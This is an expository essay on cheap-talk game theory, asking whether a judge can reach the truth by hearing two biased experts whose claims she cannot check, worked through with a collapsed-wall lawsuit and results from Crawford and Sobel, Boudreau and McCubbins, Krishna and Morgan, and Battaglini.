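# Can debate between two experts whose claims cannot be checked lead a judge to the truth?

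## What does it mean for a judge to hear two experts she cannot check?

People often have to decide questions they cannot answer themselves, so they rely on others who know more. Jurors and voters are often in this position, and the people who inform them often have a stake in the decision. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a contest between two interested parties brings out the truth. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled how much a decision-maker can learn from such parties. More recently, AI researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge.

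Suppose a garden retaining wall has collapsed and the homeowner is suing the builder. Her engineer testifies that the builder put in too little steel. The builder's engineer testifies that there was plenty of steel and that freak rain brought the wall down. Both engineers examined the rubble before a contractor carted it away, and both know what happened. A juror has to decide whether the builder is liable, but she has never calculated the load on a wall and won't learn how during the trial.

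The juror is the *judge*, meaning whoever makes the decision after hearing the experts. The engineers are the *experts*, meaning only that they know more than she does about the right answer and speak to her before she decides. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls her predicament the "novice/2-expert problem". He traces it to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender, and compares it to the predicament of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. Some philosophers hold that a person's bare word gives a hearer at least some reason to believe it. Goldman points out that this doesn't help the juror, because she cannot believe both engineers at once. She needs some further fact about the two of them.

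The further facts that Goldman suggests for the eyewitnesses are mostly about competence, such as whether the witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. In the wall case, the juror could confirm that both engineers are fully qualified and still not know which one to believe. Her problem is their motives, and how serious it is depends on what each engineer wants and how much of that she knows.

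### What the experts want

Suppose that one expert gains when the judge decides correctly (an *aligned expert*) and the other gains when she decides wrongly (an *opposed expert*). The judge knows that she has one of each, but she can't tell which is which. Courts rarely produce this arrangement in a pure form, but Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) created it in a laboratory for *Nothing But the Truth?*. They gave their subjects multiple-choice maths problems and, before each one, showed the correct answer to two people drawn at random from the group. One of the two earned 50 cents for every subject who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every subject who answered wrongly. For the other, these payments were reversed. Each told the subjects "a" or "b", and was free to lie. The subjects knew these rules, but not which person had which incentive.

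The subjects did not know that there was a 70 per cent chance that the second speaker was the opposed one. Boudreau and McCubbins note that if the subjects had known this, they should have ignored him and followed the other speaker. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) studies a related case with several experts, in which the judge is unsure which of them are aligned and which push one outcome regardless of the truth.

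The engineers in the trial are *advocates*, experts who each want one particular verdict whatever the truth is. The juror knows which verdict each man wants because she knows who called him. As in the laboratory case, exactly one of the two wants the correct verdict, and she doesn't know which one. Unlike an opposed expert, though, an advocate would want the same verdict if the truth were different. The homeowner's engineer wants a finding against the builder whether the steel was short or ample, so the juror has reason to expect the same testimony from him either way.

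Some conflicts are milder. Suppose the jurors have found the builder liable and must now set the damages. The homeowner's engineer wants an award somewhat above the true cost of repair, but not so high that an appeal court would throw it out, and the builder's engineer wants one somewhat below. An expert's *bias* is the distance between the decision he wants and the one that is best for the judge. Here both biases are moderate, and the judge knows their size and direction. Each expert wants a higher award when the true cost is higher, so the award he wants rises with the one that is best for her, though the two are never equal.

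### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

The engineers' opinions about the steel are close to what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning statements that bind nobody, cannot be checked and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Such talk can still have consequences, because the listener acts on it and her action may matter a lot to the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996) insist on this point in *Cheap Talk*, against colleagues who ask why anybody would tell the truth when lying carries no direct penalty.

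Now suppose that the builder's own delivery notes survive and show how much steel went into the wall. If the juror can confirm that they are genuine, they are *checkable evidence*, a statement or document whose truth the judge can confirm. The builder can withhold such a document, but he can't fake it. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work uses either models in which people may withhold information but not lie, which go back to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, or models of cheap talk. Real testimony falls between the two, since a witness who lies risks a perjury charge, a harsh cross-examination and the loss of future clients. Pure cheap talk is the limiting case with none of these risks.

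Theorists work out what cheap talk can achieve by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The expert's strategy is a rule for what to say given what he knows, and the judge's is a rule for what to decide given what she hears. In equilibrium, she must know his rule and use the laws of probability to draw conclusions from what he says.

Farrell and Rabin give an example with a single expert. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The Rayco Corporation thinks high and low ability are equally likely, and must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco gains 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, Rayco can believe what she says, because a lie would get her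 the wrong job. Rayco can then place her correctly on her word alone, and gains 2 on average.

The same situation has another equilibrium. Suppose Rayco ignores everything Sally says. Then she has no reason to make what she says depend on her ability, and if it doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore her. It gives her the undemanding job every time, for an average gain of 1.5. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, which the glossary to *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one in which what the sender says does not depend on what he knows, and the receiver's action does not depend on what she hears. Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it an absurd prediction when the two sides want the same thing and share a language, because people ordinarily start from what words mean and then ask "Why would she want me to think that?" That seems right, so the existence of a babbling equilibrium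 shows very little, and the worrying situations are those in which babbling is the *only* equilibrium.

Such a situation arises if we change only the pay for the demanding job, raising it until Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She is then an advocate. If Rayco believed the words "my ability is high", she would say them in either case, so Rayco can't rely on them. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, prove a general result for one expert and a judge with two possible decisions. Talk can be informative only if there is some state of the world in which both of them want one decision and another state in which both want the other. An advocate fails this test because there is a decision he never wants, and an opposed expert fails it because he and the judge never want the same decision. So neither, on his own, can tell a juror anything about a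 yes-or-no verdict. Following earlier cheap-talk models, Boudreau and McCubbins predicted that a judge would also learn nothing from an aligned and an opposed expert together if she could not tell which was which.

### One expert with a small bias

An expert with a moderate bias can still share some interests with the judge. The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* remarks that a theme of these models is how often some alignment exists. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) made this point with a model that is useful to work through with numbers, because almost everything theorists have said about two biased experts starts from it.

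In this version of the damages case, only the homeowner's engineer speaks. Rebuilding the whole wall would cost $100,000. The true cost of repair is a fraction θ of that, and the juror considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She picks an award y, also expressed as a fraction of $100,000, and wants it as close to θ as possible, so her loss is (y − θ)². The engineer's loss is (y − θ − 1/40)². His bias of 1/40 means that he wants the award to be $2,500 above the true cost, whatever that cost is.

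He cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the juror took his number at face value, he would add $2,500 to it. If she learned to subtract $2,500, he would add $5,000, and so on without end. But his words can still inform her if their meaning is imprecise, as Farrell and Rabin explain. Suppose the juror will understand him to be saying one of only a few things, such as "low" or "middling". The smallest exaggeration available to him may then be larger than he wants, which would give him a reason to tell the truth.

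This works only if the categories have the right boundaries. When the juror hears that θ lies in some interval, her best award is the midpoint. An engineer who finds that the true cost is on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or else engineers with figures just to one side of the boundary would misreport. So his preferred award, the boundary plus 1/40, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 1/10. Four intervals of lengths 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10 add up to 1, so the boundaries fall at 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10, which the economists Krishna and Morgan also give for this case. A fifth interval won't fit, because the lowest would have length zero.

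The engineer can convey that the damage is below $10,000, between $10,000 and $30,000, between $30,000 and $60,000, or above $60,000, and the juror awards $5,000, $20,000, $45,000 or $80,000 respectively. At the first boundary, where the true damage is $10,000, he would like an award of $12,500, which is $7,500 away from both the $5,000 and $20,000 awards. The categories are narrower at the low end because he is tempted to overstate the damage, which makes a low figure from him easier to believe.

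With no advice, the juror would award $50,000 every time, and her average squared loss would be 1/12. The four messages reduce it to 1/120, so her typical error (the square root of the average squared loss) falls from about $28,900 to about $9,100. That is still much larger than the engineer's bias of $2,500. If she could commit in advance to awarding whatever he asked for, she would be wrong by only $2,500 each time. But she can't, and the vagueness that keeps him honest causes more error than his bias would.

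There are also coarser equilibria, with three intervals, two, or just one, which is babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the expert learns the facts, both sides do best on average with the finest partition, and that if they settle on it, the judge does better the closer their preferences are. With a bias of 1/10, the finest partition has only two intervals, split at 3/10, and with a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem stands. Under some conditions, a second biased expert can restore part of the precision that one expert has to withhold.

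### When hearing experts helps

The natural baseline in all of these cases is the judge's *no-advice accuracy*, which is how often she would be right if she heard nobody. (For a graded decision such as damages, it is how close she would come to the right amount.) Hearing the experts helps if she does better than that. For a yes-or-no question the baseline needn't be 50 per cent, because judges usually start with some knowledge or opinion. If a juror would get 70 per cent of such cases right alone but gets 65 per cent right after hearing two engineers, the engineers have done harm, even though she still does better than chance. Boudreau and McCubbins measured the baseline directly, with a control group who answered the maths problems without advice. The top of the scale is *full revelation*, where the judge decides as if she knew everything the experts know.

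In theory, listening to the experts can't hurt the judge on average. Kamada and Siththaranjan observe that in any equilibrium she does at least as well on average as she would by ignoring the message, because she can always ignore it. But this holds only if she understands how the experts are behaving and draws the right inferences. A real juror may be swayed by the more confident engineer and do worse than if she had heard neither of them. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and it is difficult to answer in real trials because nobody has an independent record of the correct verdict to compare with the jury's.

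Whether the experts tell the truth is a separate question from whether the judge decides correctly, so counting honest statements is no substitute for counting correct decisions. Farrell and Rabin describe an equilibrium in which an able Sally says that her ability is low and a less able Sally says that it is high. Rayco knows that she says the opposite of the truth, so it learns her ability and gives her the right job every time. Conversely, both experts might tell the truth to a judge who had decided to ignore partisan witnesses, and she would gain nothing from it. That would not be an equilibrium, since she would do better to listen, but a real juror could make the mistake.

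A juror might judge more accurately after hearing two partisan engineers than with no advice, but still less accurately than if she had heard one neutral engineer. Legal systems differ on which she gets. In an *adversarial procedure*, traditional in English and American courts, the opposing parties gather the evidence and present it to a passive judge. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, more familiar in continental Europe, the judge or another neutral official leads the inquiry and would probably choose the engineer.

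## Why does cheap-talk theory tell the judge to ignore two opposed experts?

Boudreau and McCubbins predicted that subjects who could not tell which of two opposed experts shared their interests would gain no more from hearing both than from hearing either one alone, even though each expert could contradict the other. They treated the two experts' statements as one joint signal and applied a model of a single speaker from *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins. That step needs more argument than Boudreau and McCubbins give it, because two biased experts can sometimes convey things that neither could convey alone. In this case, though, a short proof shows that their prediction was right.

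### Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for persuasion

In the 1998 model, as Lupia's slides (2004) summarise it, a voter chooses between two options after a speaker tells her "better" or "worse". He can lie, and she is unsure what he wants and how much he knows. If nothing outside the conversation constrains him, he can persuade her only if she believes that he knows what she doesn't and shares her interests.

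To see how strongly she must believe the second of these, suppose the right answer is either a or b, and she gives a the probability p. The speaker knows the answer. He is aligned with probability w and otherwise opposed. If she takes him at his word, an aligned speaker will name the right answer and an opposed one the wrong answer, so what she hears is true with probability w. When p is 0.5, she should follow him if w is above 0.5. If w is below 0.5, she can't do better by choosing the opposite of what he says, because both kinds of speaker would expect this and switch the answers they name.

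A judge who already leans towards one answer needs to trust the speaker more than that. When p is 0.6, hearing "b" should change her mind only if 0.4w is greater than 0.6(1 − w), so w must be above 0.6. Lupia and McCubbins, in the passage that Boudreau and McCubbins quote, say only that persuasion is possible if the listener thinks common interests more likely than conflicting ones. A speaker who meets that condition still shouldn't change the judge's mind if she is more confident in her own answer than she is that the speaker is on her side.

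Their model also includes outside forces that can replace trust, such as a penalty for lying. Boudreau and McCubbins's payments show how large the penalty has to be. With 11 subjects listening, the opposed expert earns $5.50 if all of them answer wrongly and loses $5.50 if all of them answer correctly, so he can gain at most $11 by lying. With a $15 penalty, telling the truth is therefore his best choice whatever he expects the subjects to do, and since they know this, they can believe him. With a $5 penalty, he gains by lying if the lie moves more than five subjects from the right answer to the wrong one. Whether he lies then depends on how hard he thinks the problem is and whether he thinks anyone is listening.

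Verification makes a lie less likely to succeed. In the laboratory version, the experimenter sometimes replaced false statements with true ones before the subjects heard them. If a lone speaker always lies and the experimenter corrects him 80 per cent of the time, four in five of the statements that reach the judge are true. She should then listen to them as she would to a stranger who had an 80 per cent chance of being aligned with her. Lupia and McCubbins give a similar role to effort that the listener can see is a burden to the speaker.

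Without any of these forces, and with w at 0.5, the judge learns nothing from a single speaker. The question is whether she gains anything from hearing two speakers when she knows that exactly one of them is on her side.

### The imitation argument

Suppose the right answer is a. The aligned expert makes his best case for a, and the opposed expert says what the aligned expert would have said if the answer were b. If the right answer is b, the opposed expert likewise says what the aligned expert would have said for a. Either way, the judge hears the speech an aligned expert would give for a and the one he would give for b. She doesn't know which expert is aligned with her, so she can't tell from the speeches which answer is right.

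The opposed expert doesn't have to imitate the aligned expert in equilibrium, as long as he could. Imitation would hold the judge's accuracy down to what she would achieve alone. Since he wants her accuracy to be as low as possible, his equilibrium strategy must keep it at or below that level. But the judge can always ignore both experts, so her accuracy can't fall below that level. In every equilibrium, she therefore does exactly as well as if she had heard nobody.

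In symbols, let A(m) be the probability that the aligned expert says m when the answer is a, and let B(m) be the probability that he says m when the answer is b. The imitator uses B when the answer is a, and A when it is b. Each of the two is equally likely to speak first. When the answer is a, the probability that the judge hears m from the first speaker and n from the second is

½A(m)B(n) + ½B(m)A(n).

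When the answer is b, it is

½B(m)A(n) + ½A(m)B(n),

which is the same number. (If the aligned expert speaks differently when he goes first, A and B each come in two versions, and the sums still match.) Whatever rule the judge uses to turn messages into decisions, she will therefore choose a with the same probability, q, whether a is right or not. Her accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is her accuracy without advice.

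If p is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for every q, so against an imitator the judge will be right half the time whether she follows the first speaker, follows the second or tosses a coin. If p is 0.6, her accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2q. She is right 60 per cent of the time if she always answers a, as she would have done alone, and 50 per cent of the time if the experts' disagreement makes her toss a coin. A judge who starts with a leaning can therefore become less accurate by listening. In this situation the experts' disagreement is no evidence against what she believed before, so it gives her no reason to go back to even odds.

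Boudreau and McCubbins discuss a judge who hears "a" from both experts. They say she has no reason to think that the opposed expert would give up a chance to deceive her, or that the aligned one would give up a chance to help her, so she can't tell whether both have told the truth or both have lied. They then suppose that everybody is known to tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing. The aligned expert would always be truthful, and two statements of "a" would mean that the answer was a. But for that reason the opposed expert would always lie, and the judge would never hear the two agree.

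This argument depends on the two speakers being equally likely to be the one aligned with the judge. If one is more likely to be aligned, and the judge knows which, the two halves of each sum have different weights and no longer match.

### Why longer arguments make no difference

Boudreau and McCubbins predicted no improvement even when the experts gave reasons and answered each other, though this would seem harder than making a single statement for an expert defending a falsehood. In their sessions of this kind, each expert had three chances to offer a reason, which he either chose from a menu of correct and incorrect ones or wrote himself, and the subjects read the transcript.

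The imitation argument applies to these sessions almost unchanged. Let A be the aligned expert's plan for the debate when the answer is a, including how he opens, how he replies to each thing his opponent might say, and when he concedes a minor point. Let B be his plan for when the answer is b. If the opposed expert follows B when the answer is a, and A when it is b, then in every debate one expert follows A and the other follows B. The transcripts are therefore the same, on average, whichever answer is right, however many rounds there are. Cross-questioning doesn't help, because a plan can include answers to any question the judge might ask.

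But the opposed expert must be able to carry out the plan he borrows. Boudreau and McCubbins make an exception for a reason "sufficiently clear that it allows subjects to self-verify their answer", and the argument fails in that case. If the aligned expert plans to write out a short proof that the subjects can follow line by line, nobody can do the same for the wrong answer, because no such proof exists. The imitator fails because the judge can check a step, so giving the experts more time to talk doesn't hinder him unless it produces a step that she can check.

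### Two known advocates

In a trial, the jurors know which side called each engineer, so neither engineer is pretending to be someone else and the imitation argument doesn't apply as it stands. The theory still leads to the same conclusion about a yes-or-no verdict, because one engineer's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game) and the stakes are the same whether the steel was short or ample.

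Given a fixed way in which the juror reaches verdicts, the homeowner's engineer picks the words most likely to produce a finding of liability, and the builder's engineer picks the words least likely to. They face the same contest whether the steel in the wall was short or ample, because the same words are open to them in both cases and have the same effect on the juror. The contest therefore has the same result on average, so the builder is no more likely to lose when the steel was short than when it was ample.

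The algebra takes two lines. Let r(x, y) be the probability that the juror finds the builder liable when the homeowner's engineer says x and the builder's engineer says y. Let x₁ and y₁ be what they say in equilibrium when the steel was short, and x₂ and y₂ what they say when it was ample. When it was ample, the builder's engineer could have said y₁ instead of y₂, and in equilibrium that wouldn't have helped him. When it was short, the homeowner's engineer could have said x₂ instead of x₁, and that wouldn't have helped him either. So

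r(x₂, y₂) ≤ r(x₂, y₁) ≤ r(x₁, y₁).

The same reasoning with the two situations exchanged gives

r(x₁, y₁) ≤ r(x₁, y₂) ≤ r(x₂, y₂).

Both lines can hold only if r(x₁, y₁) and r(x₂, y₂) are equal. If the engineers choose their words at random, r is the average over what they might say, and the same argument applies. Suppose the juror starts out 60 per cent sure that the steel was short. She finds the builder liable with the same probability r whether or not it was, so she is right with probability 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), which is again at most 0.6.

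This proof relies on there being only two verdicts, with each expert preferring a different one. When the judge has more choices, an expert who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can still be informative if some of those choices suit him equally well. For example, a salesman who earns the same commission on either of two mattresses will never say "buy neither", but he has no reason to lie about which one suits the customer's back. Chakraborty and Harbaugh gave conditions under which this kind of talk is informative, and *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) credits them with disproving the conjecture that such an expert can never inform anyone.

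Krishna and Morgan showed that two experts reveal nothing if their biases are extreme enough and point in opposite directions, whether the judge consults one of them or both. This holds even for questions of degree, such as the amount of damages, so a juror would learn nothing about the amount from the two sides' engineers if they were this biased.

A crude version of this follows from the two lines of algebra above. Suppose the repair could cost anything from nothing to $100,000, and the homeowner's engineer has a bias of $100,000 upwards and the builder's engineer a bias of $100,000 downwards. Whatever the true cost, the homeowner's engineer then prefers the higher of any two possible awards, and the builder's engineer prefers the lower. If r is the size of the award instead of the probability of liability, the inequalities show that the award is the same at every true cost, at least if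 the engineers don't choose their words at random. The juror awards $50,000 every time, as she would with no advice. This argument doesn't work for smaller biases, which the next section covers along with questions that have more than two answers.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each proof holds exactly under its assumptions, but some of those assumptions are strong. One is that both experts know the answer. The opposed expert can't reliably argue for the wrong answer unless he knows the right one. Suppose he has no idea, the judge thinks a and b equally likely, and each expert must say one or the other. The aligned expert tells the truth and the opposed expert guesses. Half the time he guesses right, so the two agree and the judge can be sure of the answer. The other half of the time they disagree and she tosses a coin. Her accuracy is 75 per cent instead of 50. The result for advocates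 depends less on this assumption. If the builder's engineer knows nothing and says the same thing in every trial, the homeowner's engineer is in effect a lone advocate, and he still can't tell the juror anything about liability.

The two proofs also make different assumptions about the experts' skill. The imitation argument assumes that the opposed expert is as good at defending a falsehood as the aligned expert is at defending the truth. Without that assumption, a judge who could pick out the honest speech six times in ten from its quality alone would be right six times in ten. The zero-sum argument works even if one engineer is a much better speaker than the other, because a juror who knows this will allow for it. But it assumes that neither engineer finds his case easier to make when it is true. Defenders of adversarial trials would probably reject that assumption, and the proof gives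 them no reason to accept it.

Lying must also carry no penalty. In the imitation argument, the opposed expert cares only about how often the judge is right. If he risks a perjury charge by lying, he may prefer to tell the truth and let her be right more often. Similarly, an advocate who faces that risk no longer finds the same statement equally attractive whether the steel was ample or short.

The assumption about the number of possible answers matters even with a single expert. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, if the expert's gain is always exactly the judge's loss, no equilibrium is worth more to either of them than babbling. This result doesn't extend to every hostile expert. Kamada and Siththaranjan find that a judge can sometimes do better than babbling even with an expert whose preferences are what they call "perfectly misaligned" with hers, though only if there are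 more than two states of the world.

Finally, the prediction assumes that everyone is strategic. The judge must understand what each expert would say in each situation, and the experts must lie whenever lying benefits them. Suppose instead that one opposed expert in five never lies, the rest always lie, and aligned experts always tell the truth. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the judge hears two matching, truthful statements 20 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so she is right 60 per cent of the time. The prediction therefore fails if even a modest share of opposed experts are unwilling to lie, and researchers can measure in the laboratory whether real people are unwilling.

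### A judge with some knowledge of her own

The imitation argument still holds when the judge already knows something, as long as her knowledge bears only on which answer is right. Suppose she would get 70 per cent of these questions right by herself. An imitator makes the experts' words equally likely under both answers, so they add nothing to what she knows, and she stays at 70 per cent. Boudreau and McCubbins expected their more sophisticated subjects to be better at inferring the right answer from two conflicting statements, since they might be able to solve the problem themselves. That may be so, but a subject who can do that would have been right without any advice, and on this argument the conflict adds nothing to her score.

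The zero-sum argument is more fragile because it assumes that a given pair of speeches would have the same effect on the juror whether the steel was short or ample. That assumption fails if she has information of her own. Her information tends to favour liability when the builder really is liable, so the engineers' prospects depend on the truth. Seidmann's *Effective cheap talk with conflicting interests* (1990) and Watson's *Information transmission when the informed party is confused* (1996) presented early models of a judge with private knowledge.

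Dependence on the truth isn't enough to make the engineers useful. If the juror has only a hunch about whether the builder is liable, and it might be wrong, she should still ignore them, but for a different reason. Whatever her hunch, words that count towards liability can only move her towards finding the builder liable. The homeowner's engineer will therefore always want to use the strongest such words, and the builder's engineer the weakest, so their choice of words tells her nothing that would improve her verdict.

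The juror can learn from the testimony if she knows something about a detail of the story. Suppose the builder's engineer says that a freak storm brought the wall down, and has to name one of two nights. If there was such a storm, the juror remembers which night it was. If there wasn't, she remembers one of the two nights as rather wet, and the engineer can't know which. Her memory alone doesn't help her decide, since she is equally likely to remember either night whether or not the builder is at fault. But she can clear the builder if the engineer names the night she remembers, and find against him otherwise. An engineer with a true story always passes this test, and one with a false story passes half the time. If she began with even odds, her accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though she knows the engineer is an advocate and he faces no penalty for lying. She would also catch an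 imitator half the time, so the first proof fails here as well. In effect, her memory makes a small part of the testimony checkable, but only because the engineer doesn't know what she remembers.

Knowledge of this sort doesn't always improve what a judge hears. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) reviews several models in which a better-informed judge learns less from a biased expert. She responds less to what he says, so he has more reason to exaggerate. In the paper's own model, which has one expert with a moderate bias, the judge's information can instead help communication. She has an estimate that is exactly right with some probability and is otherwise pure noise, and she can't tell which. If the expert's message fits her estimate, she gives the estimate more weight. If the two clash, she discards her estimate and relies on his message. An expert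 who exaggerates will probably clash with a correct estimate, and the award then exceeds the figure he wanted, while an honest message lets her estimate pull the award towards the true cost. In the damages case, an engineer with a bias of $25,000 could credibly tell an uninformed juror nothing, but if the juror has an estimate of this kind, the engineer can credibly send at least two different messages.

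Even slight private knowledge on the judge's part can matter. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies a single expert who wants the same thing in both of two possible states, in settings where he may have something to tell the judge. When she has even the slightest private information, the equilibrium that is best for him survives only if it tells her nothing or sometimes leaves her certain which state is true.

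## When can talk alone from two biased experts still inform the judge?

On a yes-or-no question, an opposed expert has only one false answer to give, so a judge who hears one expert say yes and the other say no learns nothing. With three or more possible answers, the experts can still inform her, because they name at most two and leave the rest unnamed.

### More than two possible answers

Suppose the wall could have fallen from any one of k equally likely causes. The aligned expert names the true cause, and the opposed expert names one of the k − 1 false causes at random. The judge can't tell the experts apart, so she tosses a coin to choose between their answers. She is right half the time, compared with one time in k without advice. With four possible causes, her accuracy rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

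To check that this is an equilibrium, we start with the judge, who hears m from one expert and n from the other. If m is the true cause, the expert who named it must be the aligned one, which has probability ½, and the other must have picked n from k − 1 false causes, so the probability of hearing this pair is ½ × 1/(k − 1). The probability is the same if n is the true cause, and no other cause is possible. The two causes are therefore equally likely, and she can't do better than choosing between them at random.

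The aligned expert can't gain by naming a false cause, since the judge would then certainly choose a false one. The opposed expert gains nothing by switching to a different false cause. If he names the true one, both experts agree, which never happens in equilibrium, so the laws of probability don't determine what the judge should then believe. If she believes, as is natural, that the cause they both named is correct, he only hurts himself. He must choose the false cause at random. If he always named the cause listed after the true one, a judge who knew this could work out the truth whenever there were three or more causes.

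Advice raises the judge's accuracy by ½ − 1/k, which is zero when k is 2. Longer arguments can't raise it above one half, because the opposed expert can still imitate an aligned one by arguing for a false cause picked at random.

The judge would also be right half the time if she followed just one expert chosen at random, because he would be aligned half the time. The second expert becomes useful when the judge knows something herself. Suppose there are four possible causes and she can rule out one of the false ones, but the experts don't know which. Alone, she would be right one time in three. With both experts, there is a one-in-three chance that the opposed expert names the cause she has ruled out, so she knows the other expert is right. Otherwise she tosses a coin to choose between them, so her accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67 per cent. With one expert chosen at random it is only 56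 per cent, because if he names the cause she has ruled out, she must still guess among the other three.

### Two engineers and one amount

Questions of degree, such as the size of an award, also have many possible answers. In the damages case, the homeowner's engineer wanted an award $2,500 too high, and his advice alone left the juror with a typical error of about $9,100. In 2001, Krishna and Morgan asked what happens when the juror also consults a second biased expert, who speaks after hearing the first.

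If both experts lean the same way, the judge provably does no better than she would with the less biased one alone. Suppose the second expert is a contractor who hopes to rebuild the wall and also wants the award to be $2,500 too high. If the true cost is $40,000 and the engineer says $42,500, the contractor prefers that figure to the truth, so he has no reason to correct it.

Experts who lean in opposite directions are more useful. Suppose the builder's engineer speaks second and wants the award to be $2,500 too *low*. The juror lets him either accept the figure he has just heard or object and name one at least $5,000 lower, which she then awards.

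Suppose the homeowner's engineer truthfully says $40,000 and the builder's engineer wants an award of $37,500. By objecting, the builder's engineer can get at most $35,000, which is as far from $37,500 as $40,000 is, so he gains nothing. If the homeowner's engineer says $43,000 instead, the builder's engineer can name any figure up to $38,000, so he names $37,500. The homeowner's engineer then gets less than the $40,000 he would have got by telling the truth. A smaller exaggeration does no better. If the homeowner's engineer says $41,000, the builder's engineer names $36,000, which is closer to $37,500 than $41,000 is.

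The threat stops working near the bottom of the scale, because the juror can't believe that a repair has a negative cost. When the true cost is under $5,000, the homeowner's engineer says only that it is under $5,000, and the juror awards $2,500. If he claimed a higher cost, the builder's engineer would object, and the award would be even lower. Above $5,000 the juror learns the exact cost, so her typical error over all cases is about $320. With only one engineer, her error was nearly thirty times as large.

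The unrevealed range is twice as wide as the second speaker's bias, so the judge should hear the less biased engineer last. The scheme fails when the smaller bias reaches $50,000, because an objection would then have to lower the award by the full $100,000. Krishna and Morgan reached a similar general conclusion, that two experts with opposing biases are always better than one unless both are extreme. They also proved that when the experts speak once each in turn, the judge never learns everything.

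A rebuttal can supply the missing part. If the homeowner's engineer claims less than $5,000 and the builder's engineer answers with a lower figure, the homeowner's engineer may insist. If he does, the juror awards $5,000 more than the builder's engineer said. Suppose the true cost is $3,000 and the homeowner's engineer says so, but the builder's engineer says $1,000. Insisting would bring an award of $6,000, close to the $5,500 that the homeowner's engineer wants, so he would insist. The builder's engineer foresees this and accepts the $3,000 figure.

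If the true cost were $1,000 and $3,000 were an exaggeration, the homeowner's engineer would want $3,500. An award of $6,000 is no closer to $3,500 than an award of $1,000, so he gains nothing by insisting, and the builder's engineer can safely correct him. With this stage added, the judge learns the true cost, whatever it is. Krishna and Morgan proved that a debate with rebuttal can fully reveal the truth when the experts have opposing biases.

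### What the juror has to believe

These schemes rely on the juror holding unlikely beliefs. To award $6,000 after the rebuttal, she must believe that the repair costs $6,000, though neither engineer has said so. Equilibrium allows this because the sequence never happens when everyone plays as expected, and equilibrium doesn't restrict what she would believe if it did. A real juror would more likely settle on $3,000 or $1,000.

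Honest mistakes also undermine the simpler scheme. If the homeowner's engineer sometimes misread the rubble, objections would occur, and the juror would have to interpret them. She would notice that the builder's engineer tends to name a figure $2,500 below what he believes, and she would add the difference back. He would then name an even lower figure, and the rule would stop working.

If neither engineer sees the other's report before writing his own, full revelation is possible without a rebuttal, but the juror may have to hold even stranger beliefs. Ambrus and Takahashi's *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (2008) shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible answers. The engineers' biases add up to $5,000 and half the range is $50,000, so they meet this condition. But suppose the homeowner's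 engineer writes $43,000 and the builder's engineer writes $40,000. If the juror awarded anything between $40,000 and $45,000, the homeowner's engineer would write $43,000 when the truth was $40,000. If she awarded anything between $38,000 and $43,000, the builder's engineer would write $40,000 when the truth was $43,000. So she has to award $38,000 or less, or $45,000 or more, which rules out both engineers' figures and everything between them.

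Experts who lean the same way are easier to handle with sealed reports. If the engineer and the contractor both want too high an award, the juror can believe the lower of their figures. Neither gains by exaggerating, because the juror will believe the other's lower, honest figure, and neither wants an award below the true amount. This works however large their biases are. It fails when they speak in turn, because the contractor can repeat the engineer's inflated figure.

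*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies a related arrangement in which two experts with identical preferences choose what to investigate before they report. If both make the same inquiry, conflicting reports prove that one of them lied, though the judge can't tell which. She can still deter lying if some decision would hurt both experts, and in at least one equilibrium she does. This doesn't work with two advocates who want opposite verdicts, because any verdict that hurts one pleases the other.

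### Questions with more than one part

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a way for the judge to learn everything without relying on strange beliefs. The decision must have at least two parts, and the two experts must be biased in different directions. The judge believes each expert only on matters where that expert's interests match her own.

Suppose a city council has to set budgets for roads and schools, and two advisers know the right amounts. Anna wants to spend $10 million more than the right amount on each. Ben wants to move $10 million from roads to schools. Ben therefore wants the same total as the council, and Anna wants the same difference between the two budgets. So the council asks Ben for the total and Anna for the difference, and works out the two amounts from their answers.

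Suppose Anna has reported the difference truthfully and Ben is thinking of overstating the total. Any false total changes both budgets by the same amount, t. Ben's ideal is $10 million below the right figure for roads and $10 million above it for schools, so in millions the squared distance between the decision and his ideal is

(t + 10)² + (t − 10)² = 2t² + 200.

This sum is smallest when t is zero, so he tells the truth. A false difference from Anna would raise one budget by t and lower the other by t, which gives the same sum for her. If the biases were $500 million instead of $10 million, only the constant would change. This is why Battaglini's result holds however large the conflict of interest is.

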